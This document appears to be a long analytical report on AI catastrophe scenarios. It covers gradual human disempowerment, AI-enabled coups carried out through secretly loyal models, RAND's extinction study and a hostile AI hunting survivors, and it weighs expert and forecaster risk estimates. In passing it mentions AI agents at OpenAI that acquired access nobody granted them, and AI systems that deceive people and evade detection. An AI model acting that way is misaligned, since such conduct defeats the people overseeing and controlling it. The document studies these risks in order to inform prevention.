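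Oil-rich countries offer a rough comparison, because their governments can raise money without taxing many workers. Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates provide generous services to their citizens, who nonetheless have limited power to replace their rulers. Norway was already a stable democracy when it became rich from oil, and it remained one. These cases suggest that people can live well after a government stops depending on their taxes, and that they are more likely to keep their political influence if strong institutions already exist. But even an oil state needs soldiers, officials and engineers, so the comparison can't show what would happen if a government needed almost nobody.

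One objection is that people could live on what they own. If AI made the economy ten times larger, even a modest pension fund might support its members comfortably. But a large part of the world's population owns almost nothing, and property is only worth something if a government protects it. Redistribution could solve the first problem, but the second is harder to solve because the powerful would have to keep respecting the claims of people they don't need.

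Another objection is that voters would notice they were losing influence. AI that faithfully served its users could warn them and help them organise, and automation doesn't take away their right to vote. Kulveit and colleagues reply that countries would still compete. A country that insisted on slow human decisions might fall behind one that didn't, just as a company would. The strength of this reply depends on how much a country would lose by keeping human oversight. Voters could reasonably accept being 1% poorer, but they might not accept losing a war.

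It is also unclear why the loss would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sequence in which authority passes to AI, people's influence erodes, and finally there is no realistic way to restore it. There is already some evidence for the first step, but very little for the last. Societies have often won back lost rights, but usually through strikes, mass protests or soldiers refusing orders, all of which work because rulers need people's cooperation. Grey and Segerie add the danger of enfeeblement, in which people rely on AI for thinking until they can no longer do the work themselves.

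### A coup with few accomplices

A small group could use the same independence from human labour to seize power quickly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even a dictator needs many people to carry out orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet troops did not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, some of the soldiers he sent to parliament held back, and its members voted the decree down within hours. Robots and AI officials that obeyed only one person would not hesitate.

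AI would also make a plot easier to hide. If each person who knows about it has a 1% chance of exposing it, a plot with 1,000 accomplices has about a 0.004% chance of staying secret. With 20 accomplices and AI doing the rest of the work, the chance is 82%.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI openly loyal to him. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve their own interests, and the army or the civil service might later use the model. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons far better than their opponents. This third route could even enable a company's executives to challenge a government.

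No army could do this today, because people still maintain the weapons, drive the lorries and guard the buildings, and Ukraine's drones need human operators. But a coup needs only enough force to hold a capital for a few days while everyone else waits to see who wins, so the danger could arise when machines make up only a small part of the armed forces.

Davidson and colleagues propose several precautions. Developers could train AI to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. Independent auditors could check models for hidden loyalties, although these may be very hard to find in a large model. Armies could buy their AI systems from several companies, so that one corrupted model would not control all of them. They could also require several officials to approve important orders. Parliaments and courts could have access to AI as capable as the executive's.

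The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how difficult the first of these could be. A model that refuses some orders can restrain a president who wants to abuse it. But the government then has to trust whoever chose which orders it refuses, and the appeals court accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably worry about this. Published rules that a legislature has approved and outsiders can test would be better than leaving the choice to a company or a general.

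Precautions against one scenario can also make another worse. Restricting the best models to one or two closely guarded projects would make them harder to steal and might reduce the pressure to race, but it would also give very few people the means for a coup. Giving many organisations access would make a coup harder but increase the number of people who could misuse the models or lose control of them.

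### Why sceptics doubt all three

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will spread through society over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when inventions arrive quickly. They expect an AI system to get important powers only after it has proved reliable in less important jobs, and they doubt that greater intelligence automatically leads to greater power. If they are right, people will have many chances to correct mistakes before AI runs an army or an economy.

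This is a good objection to the idea of a sudden takeover by a system that people have deliberately put in charge. It is less convincing when applied to what happened at OpenAI, where agents acquired access that nobody had chosen to give them. Sceptics can fairly answer that this was a failure of computer security, which companies know how to improve, and that the agents behaved strangely because they were offered rewards for impossible tasks. They can also argue that the theory is hard to refute if bad behaviour counts as evidence for it and good behaviour counts as possible deception.

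Sceptics of gradual disempowerment can point to two centuries of automation, in which machines took over most farm work and many factory jobs while wages and voting rights generally expanded. Those machines still needed people to design, operate and repair them, so this history is weak evidence about AI that could do these things too. The main disagreement is over whether such AI will exist. Some jobs would probably remain even then, where customers prefer a human or the law requires one.

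A coup would face practical obstacles even with perfectly loyal machines. The leading AI companies are only weeks or months apart in capability, so opponents would have their own AI. A new ruler would also still need electricity, spare parts and trade from people who might not cooperate. These obstacles would weaken if one group gained a long lead or if robots took over the supply of essentials.

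Slow adoption would give people more time to prepare for a takeover or a coup. It would do little to protect them against gradual disempowerment, which is slow by definition and could still happen within 30 years.

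## Which of these scenarios could end humanity?

To end humanity, a disaster would have to reach every scattered group of people or keep the survivors from rebuilding. A long worldwide blackout could kill many millions, but roughly 700 million people already live without electricity, and many of them grow much of their own food. A drone army would have to reach the people on every island and in every mountain valley.

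### The RAND extinction study

In a RAND report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025) tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and the deliberate heating of the planet. A scenario counted only if it would leave no survivors, so the collapse of civilisation was not enough. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that they asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

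They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. There are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland, and fires in the most flammable places would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. That comparison doesn't prove that people would survive, because nobody knows how much ash it would take to kill every human being.

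A pandemic was harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of the world's 8 billion people would leave

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000

people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, the disease would have to kill 99.99995%. It would also matter where the survivors were. If one person in 10,000 survived everywhere, a city of ten million would have 1,000 survivors and most villages would have none. If the disease killed everyone it infected but missed a few remote regions, whole communities would survive there, with their families, skills and food.

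Vermeer and colleagues think a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached, and that AI could help spread it quickly. The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves, as American Samoa did in 1918. It kept out the influenza pandemic and recorded no deaths from it, while the disease killed about a fifth of the people in nearby Western Samoa. An attacker would have to find such places and attack them separately. The researchers could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

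The third method came closest to disproving their hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, would be enough to make the whole Earth uninhabitable, which carbon dioxide would not do. Vermeer and colleagues call this a true extinction threat, though they are unsure what AI would contribute.

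The attacker would struggle to keep this secret. Making 300 million tonnes over 30 years requires 10 million tonnes a year, and if 1% leaked, 100,000 tonnes a year would enter the air. In 2018 scientists reported a rise of only about 13,000 tonnes a year in emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that destroys ozone, and later traced much of it to eastern China. Monitoring stations would probably notice the leak if they measured the right gas, but governments would still have to find the factories and shut them down.

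According to the RAND researchers, an AI system would need four things to cause extinction by any of these methods:

- The objective of causing extinction.
- Control over important physical systems, such as chemical plants or missile launchers.
- The ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection.
- The ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

Today's AI clearly lacks the last of these, since it would stop working soon after the people who run its power stations died. But Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

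The first requirement is the most debatable. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a system can do catastrophic harm without meaning to. People have wiped out many species by taking over their land, without wanting to destroy them, and machines that ran a growing economy without human help might do the same to people. None of the three methods RAND studied works like this. This route would require AI to control most of the planet's land and industry first, so it is a loss-of-control scenario.

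### How many people would a nuclear winter kill?

In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* reached a gloomier conclusion about nuclear war. Hindustan Times' *Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100* reports that the commission put nuclear war followed by famine in its highest category, threats that could lead to human extinction by 2100. That category also includes the malicious use of AI, including to develop biological weapons. Natural pandemics are one level down. The commission considers both the nuclear and the AI danger unlikely, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026). Vermeer says only that a nuclear war would "most likely" fall short of extinction, so the two positions may be closer than they seem.

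The famine would come from nuclear winter. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, and the soot would block sunlight for years. The most widely quoted estimates come from Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), who modelled crops, livestock and fishing in *Nature Food*:

| War | Soot | Direct deaths | Deaths from famine within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
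| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Press accounts sometimes don't make clear which war each of these figures refers to. Diena.lt's *Apokalipsė be pranašysčių* gives a death toll of more than 5 billion just after mentioning a regional conflict, but in this study only the war between the United States and Russia kills that many.

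The estimates assume that international trade stops and that each country feeds as many people as it can while the rest starve. Real governments might do better by sharing food or growing cold-tolerant crops. The outcome could also be much worse than estimated if transport, fuel supplies or public order broke down, which the model does not include.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the soot would rise high enough to stay in the air for years. A group at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the 100-weapon war in 2018 and found that only a small part would. Robock and colleagues objected that the group had modelled a suburban area with much less to burn than a dense city. There is little direct evidence, because nuclear weapons have hit only two cities, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and only the Hiroshima bombing caused a firestorm, the kind of intense fire that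 can lift soot very high.

The dispute matters much more for the number of deaths than for extinction. Even in the worst case, about a billion of the 6.7 billion people in the model survive, and Australia and New Zealand could still grow enough food for their own populations. Larger arsenals could change this. *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes that claim only about present risks, as its writer agreed after a discussion with readers. The world had more than 70,000 nuclear weapons during the Cold War, about six times as many as now, and a new arms race could bring such numbers back.

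### An adversary that hunts survivors

Unlike a nuclear winter, which ends when the soot clears, a hostile AI could keep looking for survivors. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, bases its reply to RAND on a similar point. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, it argues that an AI system would take control first and could then kill people by any method, over any period.

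An AI system might be able to take control with very little killing. The reply's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and led the Netherlands to surrender. But German troops had already invaded the country and killed many Dutch soldiers. Britain lost about 43,000 civilians to bombing over the following year, roughly seven times as large a share of its population, and did not surrender. The number of deaths evidently matters less than whether people think they can still resist. An AI system that had already infiltrated armies and governments might not have to kill anyone to take over.

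An invented example shows why persistence matters. Suppose 1,000 isolated groups are still alive, and one more disaster gives each an independent 99% chance of dying out. The chance that they all die out is about 0.004%. Now suppose that instead of this disaster, an adversary finds and destroys 10% of the remaining groups every year. After 100 years, the chance that no group is left is about 97%.

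This leaves out births and new settlements. Human populations seldom grow by more than 3% a year for long, so survivors could replace losses of 2% a year but not 10%. The search would also get harder, because the adversary would find the most visible groups first. So a persistent adversary is much more dangerous than a single disaster if it can find people faster than they multiply and can run its own factories, power stations and robots for decades.

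RAND's researchers took some of this into account, saying that an AI system would need follow-up attacks and would have to survive without people. However, they imagined it attacking a society that could still fight back. An AI system already in charge would not have to hide, and could get people to build the robots that would replace them. A reader of the reply objected that loss of control doesn't make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone. The answer was that a ruler can order some people to kill others, as happened in many genocides, and would not need to hurry.

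Past genocides support this only in part. Nazi Germany murdered about two-thirds of Europe's Jews, but many of the others lived beyond its reach or outlasted the regime. An AI system that controlled the whole planet would leave people nowhere to flee, and its rule might never end. But it is unclear why an AI system with secure control would want to kill everyone, since people would no longer threaten it. It might want their land and resources, or it might leave them alone. RAND did not study this question, and the reply mostly leaves it unanswered.

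Another objection in the reply is that RAND considered only three methods, when a superintelligence might think of others. This is a fair criticism of any claim that extinction is nearly impossible, but nobody can estimate the danger from an undescribed method. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over such risks, admitted that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). In the same article, the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade calls the AI companies' worst cases "sci-fi".

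Loss of control and engineered epidemics are therefore the most plausible routes to extinction. An epidemic alone would probably leave isolated communities alive, so it would be most dangerous if something else also prevented them from recovering.

### Disasters that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risks in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. A decisive risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk grows through many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption. None of these would be an existential threat alone, but together they weaken societies until another shock causes a collapse.

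Stanford FSI's *Today's AI Threat* compares the danger from AI to nuclear winter rather than to the immediate effects of a nuclear attack. Benjamin Boudreaux describes AI as a possible "slow-moving catastrophe" in RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024). He worries that international competition over AI could make it harder to respond to another pandemic or to climate change.

One such chain might go like this:

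1. Attackers use AI to cause a blackout that lasts for months in several large countries. Factories stop making fertiliser, medicines and spare parts, and governments use up their emergency stocks.
2. Two years later, a border clash turns into a small nuclear war. Soot reduces harvests around the world, and countries with spare food stop exporting it.
3. An engineered epidemic spreads among hungry people. Hospitals are short of medicines, and vaccine factories still lack parts.
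4. Governments lose control of much of their territory. Many of the engineers who could have rebuilt the power grids are dead, and the others have no functioning industry to supply them.

Suppose each of the three disasters would have a 1% chance of causing an irreversible collapse in a healthy world. If people recovered fully between them, the total risk would be about 3%. If each disaster instead made the next one five times as likely to cause such a collapse, the chances would be 1%, 5% and 25%, and the total would be about 29%.

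But all three disasters have to happen. If each had a 10% chance in the next 30 years and they were unrelated, the chance of all three would be only 0.1%. The chain is therefore a serious worry mainly if one disaster makes another more likely or if they share a cause. A war between great powers could cause all three, since the governments fighting it might attack power grids, use nuclear weapons and lose control of dangerous laboratories.

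There is good evidence for such chains on a smaller scale. After an earthquake devastated Haiti in January 2010, infected UN peacekeepers brought in cholera, which spread quickly through places without clean water and killed about 10,000 people. In the 14th century, northern Europe suffered a great famine and, a generation later, the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's people. Yet the population recovered within about two centuries. Haiti received outside help, and medieval farmers did not depend on power grids, so neither case shows how a modern world would cope if every country were in trouble.

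There is less evidence that AI would strengthen these links. In the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), Angela Kellett describes an 18-month project in which experts studied how AI affects nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks. She concludes that AI changes how existing risks interact. This is a reasonable expert judgement, but it does not show that one disaster involving AI has led to another.

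An attacker could also combine disasters. Vermeer and colleagues note that a pathogen would not have to kill more than 99% of people if the attacker also fired nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. They add that a smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. For example, if the survivors had a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, the total risk would be about 10% over a recovery lasting a century and 63% over one lasting 1,000 years.

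### When is a loss permanent?

The survivors of a collapse would have a long time to rebuild. People went from the first farms to factories in about 12,000 years, and the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions more. Rebuilding might be harder the second time because earlier generations have used up the most accessible coal, oil and ores, but ruined cities would contain huge amounts of refined metal, and some books would survive. Sienicki and Sienicki add that recovery need not reproduce today's technology or institutions. A collapse would probably be permanent only if something kept preventing recovery, such as a hostile AI that was still running.

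Suppose survivors of a collapse initially give it a 50% chance of being irreversible. They expect a reversible collapse to last 200 years on average, with a constant chance of ending each year. After a century without recovery, the probability that the collapse is irreversible rises only to 62%. After 1,000 years it is over 99%. This calculation depends on a guess about how long recovery usually takes.

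Permanent disempowerment is equally hard to establish. Jonathan Welburn, another RAND expert in the 2024 discussion, fears that the owners of AI could gain all the wealth and decision-making power. He thinks this would be temporary but could do harm for generations. Human rulers have always grown old, quarrelled or lost their supporters. AI systems would not age and might not need supporters, but over thousands of years they could still break down, fight each other or change their goals.

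Sienicki and Sienicki propose testing whether people can still replace the systems that make decisions, but this test applies only to the present. If a government took an important job away from an AI system and the change lasted, it would know that giving the AI that job was still reversible. If the attempt failed, the government would know that it had a serious problem, but not whether it was permanent.

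## How likely do experts and forecasters think these scenarios are?

Published estimates of the chance of an AI disaster range from 0.01% to 70%. Much of that variation arises because the questions cover different disasters and periods.

### Eighteen risks above 10%

The most detailed recent figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts rated only risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. For each risk, they divided 100 points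 among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030.

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies took no new measures against them. They also estimated the chances if everyone made practical, cost-effective efforts. The table shows five of the risks.

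| Risk | No new measures | Cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |
| Misalignment | 17% | 9% |

The experts did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and their figures for individual risks can't be added together because the risks can overlap. An AI-designed bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a single war could set off several of the other risks. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely. If the risks overlapped completely, that chance would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%.

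### A million deaths or $100 billion

Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy.

Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual economic output, which exceeds $100 trillion. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some AI risks already cost more than that every year. At $10 billion a year, such a risk would cost $50 billion over five years, so an expert who added up the losses could expect it to become "catastrophic" if its annual cost merely doubled.

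The experts gave one probability for all these kinds of harm, so the results don't show how much of that probability is for deaths. If a fifth of the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is for a million deaths and the rest is for financial or political harm, the chance of a million deaths is about 4%. If the share is a twentieth, the chance is about 1%. The 18 risks above 10% are therefore only weak evidence that experts expect mass death, though they are good evidence that experts expect serious trouble.

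### Experts and superforecasters

A much higher threshold produced much lower figures in an earlier tournament. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, brought together 80 experts on various global risks and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. They spent about four months exchanging arguments, with prizes for good forecasts and persuasive reasons. Karger and colleagues published these median estimates in 2023:

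| Event | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100 | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.4% |

Extinction here included a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The months of discussion did little to close the gap between the groups.

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. The median expert expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. On several such questions that the institute checked that year, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of about 10%, and the experts about 25%.

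The experts were less wrong about AI progress, which is a reason to take their higher risk estimates seriously. But someone who accurately predicts AI's score on a maths test can still be wrong about whether AI will kill people, and the institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of existential risk.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. Its 2022 survey had 738 respondents. According to *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), they gave a median probability of 5% that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

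*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The general question covered extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no time limit. The median answer was 5%, but a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16%. Other respondents were asked only about disasters caused by people's inability to control AI. Their median was 10%, even though a disaster with one cause can't be more likely than the same disaster with any cause. Mentioning loss of control may have made such a disaster easier to imagine.

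In September 2026 AI Impacts published its 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The researchers responded before the recent incidents with AI agents, so their answers don't take those incidents into account.

Judging by its title, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) also reports chatbots' answers to the general question from 2023. These answers add little, because the models learned from what people had already written about the risk.

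### From five years to thirty

If the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year, a 10% chance over five years means

1 − 0.9^(1/5) = 2.1% a year

Over ten years the chance is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, and over thirty years it is 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47%.

The same method makes other estimates easier to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several researchers' estimates of the chance of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gave more than 10% within a decade, or about 1% a year. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, or about 33% a year. The tournament's AI experts gave 3% by 2100, or about 0.04% a year. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% but no date, so his estimate can't be converted to a yearly rate.

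A constant rate is doubtful, however. AI is changing quickly, and so are the defences against it. If the greatest danger comes when AI first surpasses people, the risk could rise steeply and then fall. Estimators may also be unsure what the rate is, in which case every safe year is some evidence that it is low. Each row of the table starts from a 10% chance over the first five years:

| What happens to the yearly risk | Ten years | Thirty years |
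|---|---|---|
| It halves every five years | 15% | 19% |
| Either there is none, or it is 20% per five years (equally likely) | 18% | 37% |
| It stays constant | 19% | 47% |
| It rises by half every five years | 23% | 90% |

The assumption hardly matters over ten years, but over thirty years it affects the result more than most disagreements about the starting figure do. The MIT study cannot be used to support any of these four rows, because its experts considered only the period to 2030.

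### When will AI reach human level?

Most of the worst scenarios need AI that is much more capable than today's. The fastest prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. In their November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all intellectual work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

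They changed their minds mainly because of a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November was below 4% under even the project's most aggressive model.

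The project's forecasts have moved substantially, first later and then earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted that AI would fully automate coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* notes that Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher then moved from about 2030 to 2027 after the METR report. Updating on new evidence is sensible, but forecasts that move by years within months should have wide margins of error.

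Several writers dispute the November forecast. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR studied AI research, while surpassing experts in other fields may require data that is slow to collect. He also thinks more computing power for experiments may explain some of the acceleration. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the length of real tasks its AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Noahpinion observes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that METR's report is hard for outsiders to check because it relied partly on unpublished data and on Anthropic's own measure of capability. Mowshowitz takes the report seriously but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 a little below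 50%.

The slowest current forecasts come from large panels. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey in April and May 2026, uses a demanding definition of AGI, requiring it to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If it did arrive by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years before the experts did. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts.

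Disagreement about when human-level AI will arrive may affect estimates of the thirty-year risk less than disagreement about how dangerous it would be. If its arrival carries a 10% chance of catastrophe whenever it happens, someone who is 90% sure it will arrive by 2050 should expect a 9% risk by then. The panel's figures imply roughly a 40% chance of arrival by 2050, which would give a 4% risk. These two risks differ by about a factor of two, while estimates of how dangerous the AI would be differ far more. A later arrival would also give people more time to prepare, which could reduce the 10% itself.

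### Who answers, and what they answer

People who study a risk for a living may have chosen the subject because it already worried them. Some members of the MIT panel had nominated themselves. Among those invited directly or nominated by a colleague, only 20% of the people the researchers could track completed the survey. General surveys may lean the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that they may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive progress than staff at the leading companies. A survey's results could therefore also depend on how many academics it includes.

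How researchers combine the answers also affects the result. The MIT figures are means, while AI Impacts usually reports medians. If nine experts say 3% and one says 80%, the median is 3% but the mean is almost 11%. The MIT format may have raised the figures further, because people who divide points among several categories tend to give some to each. An expert with no idea might put 20 points on each of the five levels, which would mean a 20% chance of catastrophe, close to the study's highest average of 21.5%. But the experts had to think about reasons and read other people's, so they were presumably not just guessing.

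The wording of a question can change what a forecast means. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of its members would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of the scenario. But an expert who was certain that progress would be slow would have answered 25% if they expected a quarter of the panel to say it had been rapid. The institute corrected the report after criticism, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

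Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the survey asked about the full automation of every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. Customers or laws might keep people in some jobs after machines could do them, but probably not for 69 years, so the wording of the question probably explains much of the gap.

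Splitting a scenario into steps, as Carlsmith did for power-seeking AI, makes the reasoning easier to examine. But if the steps depend on each other, the total can be badly wrong even when the estimate for each step is accurate. Suppose a disaster needs five steps, each with a 30% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of all five is 0.24%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that governments are at war, and that war makes each step 90% likely. Each step can still have a 30% chance overall, but the chance of all five is about 6%, or about 25 times as high.

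Human extinction has no past cases to check forecasts against, and no survey method can fix that. A weather forecaster who says there is a 10% chance of rain can check whether it rained on about one in ten such days, but nobody can do this for extinction. A record of good short-term forecasts only partly makes up for this.

### Dark speculation

Insurers often have to price disasters that have never happened. In a 2024 exercise under America's terrorism insurance programme, they estimated their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The government specified the street corner, the explosive and the wind direction.

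*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this regularly for AI. One group would write detailed stories of catastrophes. Insurance experts would then estimate each story's probability and the losses it would cause, taking account of any real incidents. An agency would combine and publish the results, and the process would start again with a new story.

The calculation at the centre of the proposal comes from insurance. If N disasters happen in a given period and the losses are Z₁, Z₂ and so on, the total loss is

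X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

The expected loss per year is the average number of disasters a year multiplied by the average loss per disaster. For instance, a disaster with a 1% chance each year and an average loss of $200 billion has an expected loss of $2 billion a year. A government could compare that figure with the price of preventing the disaster.

Carpenter and colleagues divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined and those that nobody has. An analyst who counts only the first kind will underestimate the total, and writing more stories should reduce this error. The method could also calm exaggerated fears, because a vague threat may look less likely once someone has to explain each step. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and the insurers independent, which should make the probability estimates depend less on how gripping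 a story is.

Adding detail to a scenario makes its losses easier to estimate but its probability harder. A bomb on a particular corner in Atlanta is almost impossible, while a similar bomb somewhere in the United States is much more likely. The insurers would have to judge a whole family of similar events, and their answer would depend on how broadly they defined it. They also normally correct their prices by comparing them with claims, which don't exist for disasters that haven't happened. The method therefore seems best suited to something like a month-long blackout, where parts of the chain of events have happened before, and would be least useful for extinction.

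### Should anyone give a number?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI were too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters have no set of similar past events to count and no established theory from which to calculate the risk. Carpenter and colleagues similarly argue that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the possible outcomes. A precise figure such as 5% can also look like a measurement when it is only someone's impression.

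But avoiding numbers can hide disagreement about how large a risk is. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union and its allies would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of their chiefs, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Governments also have to decide how much to spend on AI safety, and any decision implies some view of how large the risk is.

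A reasonable compromise is to use the numbers mainly to find where people disagree, and not to base policy on whether the risk is 5% or 10%. Comparisons between one panel's estimates are also more useful than the absolute figures. The MIT experts thought practical measures would cut most of the largest risks by roughly half, which could be right even if all their estimates were too high. However, the study did not specify the measures, so the experts may have imagined different ones.

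Researchers can at least test the narrower probabilities that Sienicki and Sienicki prefer, such as the chance that staff notice dangerous behaviour in time to act. A company could release a deliberately misbehaving agent in a sealed copy of its network 100 times, without telling the staff on duty, and publish how often they stopped it before it got out.
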